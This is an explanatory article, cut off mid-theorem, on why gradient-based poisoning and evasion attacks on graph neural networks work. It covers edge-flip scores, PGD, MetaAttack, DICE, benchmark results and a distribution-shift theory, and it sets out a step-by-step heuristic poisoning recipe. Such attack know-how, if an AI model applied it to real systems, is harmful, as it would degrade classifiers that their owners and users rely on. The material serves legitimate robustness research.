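# Why gradient-based adversarial attacks do so much damage: data-distribution and rival explanations for poisoning and evasion

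## How gradient-based attacks work, and what needs explaining

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's data that raises the model's error rate. Most attacks rely on gradients. The attacker differentiates the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are, with respect to the data, and then changes the data where the derivative predicts the largest increase in loss. These changes usually do far more harm than random changes of the same size, and researchers disagree about why. In *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for graph neural networks (GNNs), which classify the nodes of a network by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. They argued that the attacks work by making the distributions of training data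 and test data more different. Comparing this explanation with its rivals requires knowing what the attacks compute and how much harm each one does.

### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker can interfere with a classifier before or after it is trained. If the classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, an evasion attack alters a photograph by a few brightness levels per pixel so that the trained model, whose parameters are now frozen, mistakes a cat for a dog. A poisoning attack alters some of the labelled photographs before training, so that the resulting model performs worse on photographs the attacker has not altered.

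Poisoning is harder to compute than evasion because the attacker must work out what model training will produce from the altered data, and then how badly that model will perform. In evasion the model is already fixed, so the attacker only has to compute how its loss responds to a change in the input.

Graphs blur this division. The standard test case is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 documents joined by 5,429 citation links. Each document is a node whose feature vector lists the words it contains, and it belongs to one of seven subject classes. The model is given the classes of a few nodes and has to predict the rest. This is called transductive learning, because the unlabelled nodes are in the graph during training, along with their features and links. In inductive learning the test cases are absent from training, as with the cats and dogs. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial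 Attack on Graph Structured Data*, give the example of a model that learns from whole molecules and then classifies molecules that were not in its training data.

In the transductive case, training and test nodes share one graph, so an attacker who can edit links can edit them anywhere. In Cora, for example, the attacker can link two test documents, or a training document and a test document, and the model then both trains and predicts on the altered graph. An attacker who poisons an image dataset, by contrast, can change only the training set.

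Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, concluded that evasion is unrealistic in this setting, because the owner must train the model again on the manipulated graph before it can predict anything. How far that holds depends on how often the owner retrains. A model that stays in service for a month while users add and drop links is a fixed model for that month, and later papers have gone on studying both cases. A survey by Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, puts them into a single formula. The attacker looks for an altered graph Ĝ, within some limit on the number of changes, that solves

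maximise L(f(Ĝ; θ\*)), where θ\* minimises the training loss on G′.

Here f is the model and θ\* its trained parameters. The formula describes evasion when G′ is the original graph G, and poisoning when G′ is Ĝ. Much of the difficulty of poisoning comes from this substitution, because θ\* then changes whenever the attacker changes an edge.

### How neighbours enter a prediction

The graph convolutional network (GCN) is the usual victim in these experiments. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, built it from layers that each do three things: mix every node's features with those of its neighbours, multiply the mixture by a matrix of trainable weights, and pass the result through a simple non-linear function. The mixing step is where the graph comes in. For node i it computes

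hᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ / √(dᵢdⱼ),

where j runs over node i and its neighbours, xⱼ is the feature of node j, and dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i plus one for the node itself.

An invented graph of four nodes shows the step at work. Nodes 1 and 2 belong to class A and have the features 1 and 2. Nodes 3 and 4 belong to class B and have the features −1 and −2. One edge joins 1 to 2 and another joins 3 to 4, so that every d equals 2. For node 1 the mixing step gives

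h₁ = 1/2 + 2/2 = 1.5.

If the weight is 1 and the non-linear function is left out, node 1's value is 1.5. The model assigns positive values to class A and converts the value h to a probability with the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−h)), which gives 0.82 here. Two thirds of the 1.5 came from node 2. If node 2's feature had been −2, node 1's value would have been −0.5 and the model would have put it in class B, even though node 1's own feature and edge were unchanged.

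Kipf and Welling's standard model stacks two layers, so a prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away. Training compares predictions with labels only on the labelled nodes, but unlabelled nodes still affect training because their features feed into the predictions for their labelled neighbours.

Mixing helps when linked nodes tend to share a class, a property known as homophily. Documents mostly cite others on the same subject, so the average over a neighbourhood is a less noisy sign of a document's subject than its own word list. Mixing also helps attackers. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) observe in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* that, with propagation over several steps, an attacker can change a node's predicted class without altering its features or edges.

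### The score of an edge flip

Suppose the attacker may flip edges, adding one where there is none or removing one that exists. Cora's largest connected component, which most experiments use, has 2,485 nodes and about 3.1 million pairs to choose from. Testing every pair would take millions of evaluations for the first flip alone, and testing combinations is infeasible, so gradient-based attacks use derivatives as a shortcut.

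Write a(u,v) for the entry of the graph's adjacency matrix that records whether nodes u and v share an edge: 1 if they do, 0 if they don't. Strictly speaking the loss has no derivative with respect to such an entry, because nothing lies between 0 and 1. But the formulas of the GCN still make sense for an edge of strength 0.3, so one can pretend that the entry varies continuously and differentiate. Dai and colleagues did this by attaching a coefficient to every pair of nodes, linked or not, which yields a derivative even for edges that do not exist yet. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

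change in loss ≈ ∂L/∂a(u,v) × change in a(u,v).

The change is +1 for an insertion and −1 for a deletion, and the expression 1 − 2a(u,v) covers both. Hence the score of a flip:

S(u,v) = ∂L/∂a(u,v) × (1 − 2a(u,v)).

An attacker who wants to raise the loss computes S for all pairs at once, flips the pair with the highest score, and repeats the process on the altered graph. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still builds on the same product of derivative and change, in attacks that spoil a model's confidence estimates without changing its predicted classes.

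The four-node graph is small enough to check the score against the truth. To keep the algebra short, replace the square-root weights by a plain average over the node and its neighbours. On this graph the two give identical values, since every node has the same degree, and the derivative of the average takes a simple form:

∂hᵢ/∂aᵢⱼ = (xⱼ − hᵢ)/dᵢ.

The missing edge between nodes 2 and 4 serves as an example. Node 2 has the value 1.5 and node 4 has the feature −2, so the derivative for node 2 is (−2 − 1.5)/2 = −1.75. By symmetry, node 4 moves 1.75 in the opposite direction, which is also the wrong direction for a node of class B. The loss L is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right class, summed over all four nodes. At a value of 1.5, this loss rises by 0.18 for each unit that a node moves in the wrong direction. The score is therefore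 0.18 × 3.5, or about 0.64. The scores for the other pairs are computed in the same way.

| Pair | Flip | Score | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | delete | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 3–4 | delete | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 1–3 | insert | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 1–4 | insert | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2–3 | insert | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2–4 | insert | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The deletions score zero because removing the edge 1–2 takes as much from node 1 as it gives to node 2. The true effect is slightly above zero, which the straight-line approximation misses. The other scores are close to the true effects and rank the pairs correctly, as is almost inevitable on a graph this simple. The approximation is much more likely to be wrong with two layers, thousands of nodes and a victim model that retrains. Zügner and colleagues had already warned in 2018 that gradient methods are suboptimal for discrete data.

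### Projected gradient descent on edges

Repeatedly flipping the best pair is greedy because it fixes each edge change before evaluating the next. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by adapting projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for attacking images. The basic attack targets a model with fixed, known weights.

The attacker gives each pair of nodes a number s between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability of flipping that pair. These numbers must add up to no more than the budget, the permitted number of flips. The attacker then repeats three operations.

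1. Differentiate the loss with respect to all the numbers s, and move each of them a step in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Project the result back into the permitted set. If the numbers now exceed the budget, subtract the same amount from every one of them and cut off whatever falls below 0 or rises above 1, with the amount chosen so that the total exactly equals the budget.
3. Repeat. Xu and colleagues ran 200 rounds with a shrinking step size.

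At the end the attacker needs whole edges, so they draw random sets of flips using the final probabilities (20 sets in the paper), discard any that exceed the budget, and keep the most damaging of the rest.

On the four-node graph with a budget of one flip, PGD starts from zero with a step size of 1, so in the first round the numbers s become the scores in the table, which add up to 2.19. Subtracting 0.30 from each brings the total down to 1. The pair 2–4 now has probability 0.34, 1–4 and 2–3 have 0.25 each, and 1–3 has 0.16, while both deletions drop to zero. A greedy attacker would already have inserted 2–4. PGD has only given it the highest probability, and later rounds can still shift the weight elsewhere.

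Xu and colleagues tried two losses. One is the cross-entropy used above. The other follows Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attacks on image classifiers and uses the margin, which is the probability of the right class minus that of the strongest wrong class. The attacker pushes a node's margin down until it reaches a chosen floor, after which the node stops contributing to the gradient. With cross-entropy, the attacker keeps working on nodes that the model already misclassifies, because their loss can always rise further.

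Their paper also contains a version for victims that retrain. It alternates between a few training steps for the weights and a PGD step for the edges. The comparison at the end of this section uses the basic version, which computes its edge changes using fixed weights even though the victim later trains on the altered graph.

### MetaAttack

Zügner and Günnemann designed their 2019 attack, now generally called MetaAttack, for poisoning from the start. They assume the attacker sees the whole graph, all the features and the labels of the training nodes, but knows nothing about the victim model. The attacker therefore builds a surrogate model, takes gradients from it, and hopes that whatever harms the surrogate will also harm the victim. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function between the layers.

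The attacker first trains the surrogate once on the clean graph, in the ordinary way, and uses it to predict a class for every unlabelled node. These predictions stand in for the labels the attacker lacks. The main loop then runs as follows.

1. Give the surrogate fresh random weights and train it on the current graph, for 100 steps of gradient descent in the published experiments.
2. Compute the attack loss, the quantity that the attacker wants to raise, with the weights that came out of training.
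3. Differentiate that loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix, going back through all 100 training steps. The result is the meta-gradient.
4. Multiply each entry by 1 − 2a(u,v), as before, and flip the pair with the highest score that the constraints allow.
5. Go back to the first step, until the budget is spent.

The constraints keep the attack hard to notice. No node can lose its last edge, and the distribution of edges per node can change only slightly.

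Only the third step is unusual. Each training step computes new weights from old ones using a formula that contains the graph. The final weights are therefore a function of the graph, and applying the chain rule back to the first training step gives their gradient with respect to it. The method comes from meta-learning, where researchers differentiate through training to tune settings such as the learning rate. Zügner and Günnemann treat the graph as another such setting and tune it to make the trained model perform as badly as possible.

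What the extra work buys can be seen on the four-node graph. Let nodes 1 and 3 carry labels, let nodes 2 and 4 be the test nodes, and let training consist of a single gradient step on the weight, from 0, with step size 2/3. On the clean graph the weight comes out at exactly 1. Now insert the edge 1–3 between the two labelled nodes. With the weight held fixed, nothing happens to nodes 2 and 4, because neither has a new neighbour, and for a loss on the test nodes the score of this flip is zero. With retraining, the labelled nodes look much less distinct than before, the weight comes out at 0.44, and the model's confidence in the right class of node 2 sinks from 0.82 to 0.66. The meta-gradient gives the flip a score of 0.46, against an actual rise in loss of 0.43. A PGD attacker working against fixed weights would never have found this edge. (The full meta-gradient has one term for the direct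 effect of an edge and one for the effect through training, and a later section takes them apart.)

The loop takes a lot of computing time. To change 5% of Cora's edges, it runs 253 times and trains a surrogate from scratch each time. Zügner and Günnemann also tested approximations that need less computation. The crudest trains the surrogate and then treats its weights as constants when it differentiates.

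### Which nodes the attack loss counts

An attacker would ideally raise the loss on the test nodes, but doesn't know their labels. Zügner and Günnemann offer two substitute losses, which Li and colleagues call L_train and L_self.

L_train is the loss on the labelled nodes, computed with their true labels. Attacks try to increase it because a model that cannot even fit its training data will probably do badly elsewhere. But as Zügner and Günnemann note, a model can fit its training nodes perfectly and still misclassify the others, so an attack that uses only the training loss may miss changes that cause such errors. L_self is the loss on the unlabelled nodes, computed with the surrogate's predictions in place of the true labels. It directly estimates the loss on the nodes the attacker wants misclassified, but wrong predictions can misdirect the attack.

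In the 2019 experiments, L_self did more damage than L_train. With 5% of the edges changed, L_self raised the error rate of a GCN on Cora-ML, a relative of Cora, from 16.6% to 24.5%, while L_train raised it to 22.0%. On the citation network Citeseer, L_self raised the error from 28.5% to 34.6%, and L_train raised it to 30.3%. Wrong guesses mattered little. When Zügner and Günnemann gave the attack the true test labels, the error was 21.0% on Cora-ML and 34.2% on Citeseer, both lower than with the guessed labels. In most later comparisons, including the one below, "MetaAttack" refers to the version that uses L_self. The choice of loss also affects where in the graph the attack changes edges, which is central to the argument of Li and colleagues.

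### A rule without gradients

Judging what gradients add requires a comparison with attacks that don't use them. Random flips are the obvious baseline. A more demanding one is DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally". Marcin Waniek and colleagues devised it in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016) for a group of people who want to hide from community-detection software but lack computing power and don't know the structure of the whole network. Given a budget of b changes, the group first cuts d links among its own members, then adds b − d links to outsiders. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses DICE as its baseline, sets the share of the budget for deletions with an explicit parameter, and chooses the links to delete at random.

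For node classification, Zügner and Günnemann turned this into a rule based on classes. Each change is a deletion or an insertion with equal probability. The rule deletes only edges between nodes of the same class and inserts only edges between nodes of different classes, so it directly targets homophily. It also uses the true classes of all nodes, including test nodes, which is an advantage that none of the realistic gradient attacks has.

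### The comparison

Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, ran all of these attacks under the same conditions. They used 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, let each attack flip 5% of the edges, and trained a fresh GCN on the altered graph. Because the GCN is trained after the alteration, all the attacks count as poisoning here, whatever they were designed for. The table gives the mean percentage of test nodes that the GCN classified correctly over five runs. The standard deviation is at most 1.6 points.

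| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 73.9 | 95.0 | 85.3 |
| Random flips | 82.7 | 73.3 | 91.6 | 84.0 |
| DICE | 82.3 | 73.1 | 89.7 | 84.2 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 83.7 | 73.3 | 83.5 | 85.1 |
| PGD, margin loss | 80.6 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| EpoAtk | 82.9 | 73.0 | 94.4 | 84.6 |
| MetaAttack | 76.9 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Metacon-D | 75.3 | 63.9 | 75.2 | 75.7 |

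Polblogs is a network of political blogs with two classes and no node features. EpoAtk is a variant of MetaAttack that explores more widely before choosing an edge. Metacon-D is Yoon and colleagues' own refinement of MetaAttack. They tuned it for these experiments but ran the competitors with the settings from the original papers, so its small lead is less trustworthy than the large gaps elsewhere in the table.

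On Cora, 5% of the edges is 253 edges, and 80% of the nodes is 1,988 test nodes. Random flips lower the model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, or about 18 more errors. DICE lowers it by 1.3 points, even though it uses the true class of every node. MetaAttack lowers it by 6.7 points, or about 133 more errors, which is more than seven times the damage of random flips and about five times that of DICE. Li and colleagues set out to explain this gap. Zügner and Günnemann had seen the same gap in 2019 and called its cause "still an open question".

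PGD with the margin loss, another gradient attack, lowers accuracy on Cora by 3.0 points, less than half the drop from MetaAttack. PGD with cross-entropy leaves accuracy at 83.7%, slightly above that of the clean graph but well within the noise. Results on Citeseer and Cora-ML are roughly the same, and on all three graphs random flips do at least as much damage. EpoAtk uses the meta-gradient, yet it does no more harm than random flips on Cora and clearly less on Polblogs, though settings carried over from another paper may have weakened it.

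Zügner and Günnemann found a similar result in the 2019 comparison when they tested their crudest approximation, which ignores how training depends on the graph. On Cora-ML, it raised the GCN's error from 16.6% to 17.2%, while DICE raised it to 18.0%. On Citeseer, the error after the attack was 28.3%, slightly below the 28.5% on the clean graph.

An attack can also fail because it doesn't suit the victim model. It may be very good at finding edges that hurt a model with fixed weights, yet useless once the model is retrained. Xu and colleagues designed PGD with cross-entropy to attack a GCN with fixed weights. In that setting, it raised the error on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0% with the same 5% budget, while DICE raised it to 18.9% and MetaAttack to 22.7%. They split the data differently, with only 140 labelled nodes, so the figures aren't exactly comparable with those of 2024, but the reversal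 of the ranking is too large for the split alone to explain.

Only some gradient-based attacks on graphs are destructive, and the damage from a given attack can depend on the victim model or the dataset. PGD with cross-entropy, for example, does no harm on Cora when the model is retrained, but it lowers accuracy by 11.5 points on Polblogs. The question is therefore why certain gradient attacks are so strong. An explanation based only on the use of gradients would wrongly predict heavy damage from PGD with cross-entropy on Cora, and one based only on links between classes would have to account for DICE.

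## The claim that attacks drive training and test data apart

Li and colleagues started from where gradient attacks change a graph. Suppose that 10% of the nodes are training nodes and that an attack picks edges without regard to this. About 81% of its changes will then be between two nodes outside the training set (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), and only 19% will involve a training node. Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, checked this for MetaAttack on Cora and found the changes concentrated around the training nodes. Once the attack had changed 20% of the graph's edges, its changes between pairs of training nodes outnumbered the original edges between them. At 25%, the same was true of the links between training nodes and the rest of the graph.

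A year later, *Dealing with the unevenness* (Zhan and Pei, 2022) compared four attacks on Cora, each with a budget of 5% of the edges. Its random attack and its version of DICE only insert edges. The table gives the percentage of changes that join two training nodes, one training node and one other node, or two other nodes.

| Attack | Two training nodes | One training node | None |
|---|---|---|---|
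| MetaAttack | 10.6 | 89.0 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 22.0 | 77.2 | 0.8 |
| Random insertions | 1.0 | 17.1 | 81.9 |
| DICE | 1.1 | 17.3 | 81.6 |

To test whether the crowding matters, Zhan and Pei ran two restricted versions of MetaAttack. One could only change edges that touch a training node, and the other could only change edges that don't. With a 20% budget on Cora, a GCN's accuracy was 57.2% after ordinary MetaAttack, 55.8% after the version restricted to edges that touch training nodes, and 75.0% after the version that avoided them. DICE with the same budget also left the accuracy at 75.0%, and at every budget from 5% to 25% its results were within about one percentage point of the version that avoided training nodes. So on Cora, MetaAttack loses nearly all its lead over DICE when it can't change edges that touch training nodes, which is strong evidence that the position of the changes matters.

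### The intention score

Li and colleagues asked whether the preference for training nodes survives when the training set grows. They divide the pairs of nodes into three regions, train–train, train–test and test–test, where "test" covers everything outside the training set. The intention score of a region is

IS = (the region's share of the changed edges) / (the region's share of the original edges).

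A score of 1 means that a region's share of the changed edges equals its share of all edges. On Cora, with 10% of nodes used for training and a budget of 10%, MetaAttack changed 505 edges, of which 60 were train–train, 442 train–test and 3 test–test. The train–train region holds about 1% of the edges, so its score is (60/505)/0.01 = 11.9. All the scores below are for Cora with the same 10% budget.

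| Training share | MetaAttack train–train | MetaAttack train–test | MetaAttack test–test | PGD train–train | PGD train–test | PGD test–test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.88 | 4.86 | 0.01 | 22.18 | 4.28 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 2.04 | 1.61 | 0.29 | 4.44 | 1.41 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 2.11 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.63 | 1.30 | 1.63 | 1.52 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 3.43 | 8.89 | 1.11 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

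MetaAttack concentrates its changes on whichever set is smaller, training or test. When 90% of the nodes are training nodes, a random change has a 19% chance of touching a test node, but 71% of MetaAttack's changes do. At an even split, it spreads its changes almost evenly. PGD keeps to the training nodes at every split, and when most nodes are training nodes, it mostly links them to each other. The pattern is the same on Citeseer and Polblogs, where FGSM, a fast gradient method that Li and colleagues took from Dai and colleagues, behaves like PGD. Li and colleagues attribute MetaAttack's flexibility to the meta-gradient, which a later section examines. In the abstract on the conference website, they write that "nearly all" changes fall around the training nodes, but for MetaAttack this is true only when the training set is small.

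If an attack gets its strength from crowding around the smaller set, MetaAttack should do the most harm when one set is very small and the least when the two are equal in size. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a GCN loses under the same 10% budget.

| Training share | PGD, Cora | MetaAttack, Cora | MetaAttack, Citeseer | MetaAttack, Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 24.6 |
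| 30% | 2.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 21.6 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 22.3 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 14.3 | 5.8 | 22.2 |

The results on Cora fit this claim very well. MetaAttack's damage falls to its lowest point at a training share of 50% and then rises again, while PGD, which never switches to attacking the test nodes, becomes harmless. The Citeseer results fit roughly, but the Polblogs results don't. On Polblogs, MetaAttack lowers the model's accuracy by 20 to 25 points at every training share, including the even split, where all three of its intention scores lie between 0.8 and 1.3. Crowding alone therefore can't explain why the attack is so strong on Polblogs.

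### From positions to distributions

A classifier does badly when the data it is used on follow a different distribution from its training data. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker targeting a graph can shift either distribution or both.

An attack on edges leaves every node's own features and label alone, so a useful definition of the shift has to take in the neighbours. Li and colleagues describe each node by its community feature, the mean of its own features and those of its direct neighbours:

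x̃ᵢ = (1/|Nᵢ|) Σⱼ xⱼ, with j running over Nᵢ,

where Nᵢ contains node i and its neighbours. They then compare the distribution of community features among training nodes with that among test nodes, one class at a time, and take the average over the set of classes C:

shift = (1/|C|) Σ_c D( p_train(x̃ | y = c) ‖ p_test(x̃ | y = c) ).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) dx. It is never negative, is zero when the two distributions coincide, and is large when p puts much of its weight where q has little. The comparison goes class by class because the attack doesn't change any labels. Each class's share therefore stays the same, and any difference must come from the neighbourhoods.

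The four-node graph from the previous section shows such a shift. Only nodes 1 and 3 are labelled, and nodes 1 and 2 belong to class A. Before the attack, both class A nodes have a community feature of 1.5. Inserting the edge 1–3 lowers node 1's feature to (1 + 2 − 1)/3 = 0.67 and leaves node 2's at 1.5. The model is now trained on a class A node at 0.67 and tested on one at 1.5, which is why the weight came out at 0.44 instead of 1.

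The definition also suggests why DICE is weak. DICE scatters its changes over the whole graph, so it alters the neighbourhoods of training and test nodes in the same way. The two distributions move together, and the divergence stays near zero. Li and colleagues give this as one of two reasons, the other being that DICE uses most of its budget on the larger set. But DICE still lowers accuracy somewhat, and by more as its budget grows. Presumably it does so by mixing the classes throughout the graph, which makes them harder to tell apart even when training and test nodes match. The divergence doesn't measure that kind of harm, so it can't account for all of DICE's effect.

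Li and colleagues do not report the divergence for any real graph, attacked or clean. Zhan and Pei came closest to measuring it when they tracked the purity of nodes, the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its own class. After MetaAttack had changed 25% of Cora's edges, average purity was 42.4% among training nodes and 70.3% among the rest. With the same budget, PGD lowered the purity of the training nodes only to 62.2%.

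### Why a small training set is easier to shift

Li and colleagues connect positions to divergence with a theorem about an idealised graph with two classes, 0 and 1. Every node has k neighbours, and a share h of them, at least one half, belongs to the node's own class. Each node's features are independent of other nodes' features and follow a normal distribution whose mean, μ₀ or μ₁, depends on the class. Both classes have the same diagonal covariance matrix Λ. The attacker adds edges amounting to a fraction Δ of the existing ones, spreads them evenly over the training nodes, and always links nodes of different classes. Theorem 4.1 states that the smaller the fraction t of nodes used for training, the larger the shift.

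The proof begins by counting. A graph of N nodes has Nk/2 edges, so the attacker adds ΔNk/2 edges, which have ΔNk ends. These ends fall on Nt training nodes, and each of those nodes therefore gains

m = Δk/t

neighbours of the other class. Halving the training set doubles m.

Now take a training node of class 0. Its community feature averages k + 1 + m features, of which 1 + hk come from class 0 and (1 − h)k + m from class 1. For a test node the same holds with m = 0. The weight of the other class in the mean is therefore

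((1 − h)k + m)/(k + 1 + m) for a training node, and (1 − h)k/(k + 1) for a test node.

The covariance of an average shrinks with the number of terms, so it is Λ/(k + 1 + m) for training nodes and Λ/(k + 1) for test nodes. Both distributions are normal, and for normal distributions the divergence has a closed form. Write S = (k + 1 + m)/(k + 1) for the factor by which the attack enlarges a training node's neighbourhood, d for the number of features, and M² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΛ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) for the squared distance between the classes, measured in standard deviations. After some rearranging,

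D = ½ [ d(ln S + 1/S − 1) + (1 + hk)²/(k + 1) × (1 − 1/S)² × M² ].

The term with d measures the difference in spread between the two distributions, and the term with M² measures the difference between their means. Both are zero when S = 1 and grow as S rises above 1. (The derivative of ln S + 1/S is (S − 1)/S², which is positive for S > 1.) A smaller training set means a larger m, which increases S and therefore the divergence. By symmetry, the same holds for class 1, which completes the proof.

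To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose each node has k = 4 neighbours (close to Cora's average of 4.1), h is 0.8, and the attacker adds 5% of the edges. The other class then has a weight of 0.16 in an untouched neighbourhood. The last column assumes a single feature and classes one standard deviation apart.

| Training share | New neighbours per training node | Weight of the other class | Divergence |
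|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 3.55 | 0.51 | 0.365 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.169 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.011 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

When 10% of the nodes are training nodes, the weight of the other class rises from 0.16 to 0.40. With 50%, the same number of edges raises it only to 0.22, and the divergence is about 15 times smaller. The top row corresponds to 140 training nodes in Cora, where the average training node's community feature contains more of the other class than of its own.

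The theorem covers only changes to training nodes, but Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that an attacker should target whichever set is smaller. The formula supports this. If 10% of the nodes are training nodes, the divergence is about 0.169 when the attacker adds edges among them, but about 0.004 when the same edges go among the other 90%.

Real attacks are less tidy. Most of MetaAttack's edges join a training node to a test node, so half of each edge lands on the larger set. That turns out to matter little for the imbalance. From the counts given earlier for a 10% budget on Cora, the attack changes 2.3 links of the average training node and 0.2 links of the average node elsewhere. (Li and colleagues also turned these edges into one-way links to see which end does the damage, an experiment that belongs with the later discussion of cause and effect.)

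PGD is harder for the theory to explain. The share of its edges that join two training nodes is about twice MetaAttack's, and both ends of such edges fall in the small training set. If only the position of the edges mattered, PGD should be the stronger attack. Zhan and Pei noted this discrepancy in 2022, and their purity figures suggest it arises because PGD targets the right part of the graph but does less to fill the neighbourhoods there with nodes of other classes. The theorem assumes that every added edge links nodes of different classes.

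### What follows if the explanation is right

Attacks should do much more harm when the training set is tiny. Many papers on graph learning use the public split of Cora and Citeseer, which has 20 training nodes per class, or 140 in Cora and 120 in Citeseer. Li and colleagues compared this split with the usual one of 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes, using the same 5% budget for both. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN after poisoning.

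| Attack | Cora, public | Cora, 10% | Citeseer, public | Citeseer, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 83.6 | 69.7 | 74.6 |
| MetaAttack | 63.8 | 76.4 | 52.0 | 71.1 |
| PGD | 70.2 | 80.0 | 58.5 | 71.5 |
| FGSM | 71.2 | 80.4 | 62.5 | 72.6 |

MetaAttack lowers accuracy on Cora by 17.4 points with the public split and 7.2 with the larger training set. On Citeseer, it lowers accuracy by 17.7 and 3.5 points. The weaker attacks also do clearly more damage with the public split. (Li and colleagues label the PGD row as the version that uses the loss on unlabelled nodes. This is probably a mistake, because elsewhere in their paper that version does no harm to a retrained GCN even with twice the budget.) The difference is in the direction the theorem would lead one to expect, and it is large. But the comparison doesn't include random flips or DICE. Without them, one can't tell how much of the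 extra damage is due to the shift, because a model with 140 labels may be more fragile than one with 250 under any attack.

Attack rules that don't use gradients should also do more damage if they target the smaller of the training and test sets. Li and colleagues tested this with random flips and with DICE. On Cora and Citeseer, where the training set is smaller, they moved the changes to the training nodes, and both rules did more damage. In ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, 54% of the nodes are for training and 29% for testing, so they moved the changes to the test nodes. This improved the attacks even more. The ogbn-arxiv result is stronger evidence because an attacker who assumed that training nodes are special in themselves would have targeted the wrong set.

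Even with this gain, DICE does less damage than MetaAttack. With a 20% budget on Cora, the aimed version of DICE leaves the GCN above 65% accuracy, while MetaAttack lowers it to 60.3%. Zhan and Pei ran a similar test in 2021, forcing DICE to copy MetaAttack's positions, with 10% of the changes inside the training set and 90% next to it. This helped little at low budgets, but a wide gap opened as the budget grew, and with 50% of the edges changed, the aimed version caused 56% more errors than the ordinary one. At a 5% budget, where MetaAttack does about five times the damage of DICE, position alone seems to account for only a small part of the difference.

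Li and colleagues went furthest with a heuristic attack that puts the whole theory into a simple recipe:

1. Keep only the nodes that have fewer neighbours than average. A new neighbour changes the mean of a small neighbourhood more than that of a large one.
2. Predict the missing labels with an ordinary GCN.
3. Insert edges between nodes of different classes, some inside the training set and the rest between training and test nodes, in proportion to the sizes of those two regions. With 10% training nodes, about 5% of the new edges go inside the training set.

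The heuristic assumes that the training set is smaller than the test set. It picks edges at random within these rules, without computing any derivatives with respect to the graph. On Citeseer it does about as much damage as MetaAttack, and slightly more at low budgets. At a 5% budget it takes 0.06 seconds, compared with 129 seconds for MetaAttack. On ogbn-arxiv, MetaAttack and PGD run out of memory, while the heuristic finishes in under seven seconds.

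This is probably the best argument for the explanation, because it reproduces the damage of a gradient attack using only the theory. But Li and colleagues compare the heuristic with MetaAttack only on Citeseer, and their MetaAttack was not at its strongest there. With 5% of the edges changed, it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, whereas Yoon and colleagues measured a drop of 8.0 points with the same proportions for training and testing. The heuristic also combines targeting the training set, linking nodes of different classes and picking nodes with few neighbours, and Li and colleagues don't report what each contributes.

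Finally, an attacker who doesn't know which nodes are in the training set should lose most of the advantage. Li and colleagues gave MetaAttack and PGD a random split that differed from the one the victim used, and both attacks became much weaker, in some cases hardly better than random flips. This also suggests defenses, such as retraining the model on other nodes or on its own predictions. How well these defenses work is evidence about whether the shift causes the errors.

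Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), from the same group, maintain this view in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*. They write that poisoning can succeed on a graph by making the model either fit distorted training neighbourhoods or predict from distorted test neighbourhoods. They report that an attack becomes much weaker when the attacker spreads the changes over the whole graph to escape a defence. From this and similar results, they infer a general trade-off in which the most harmful changes also deviate most from the original data and are easiest to detect, though they acknowledge that they have not proved it.

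### Why insertions outnumber deletions

Gradient attacks add far more edges than they remove. In MetaAttack's case, Li and colleagues put the share of insertions at roughly 80%, and they use the same idealised graph to explain it. Theorem 5.1 compares an attacker who inserts edges between classes with one who deletes the same number of edges within classes, both at the training nodes. It states that insertion causes the larger shift, provided that

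Δk/(t(k + 1)) ≤ 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31 and (2h − 1)t > Δ.

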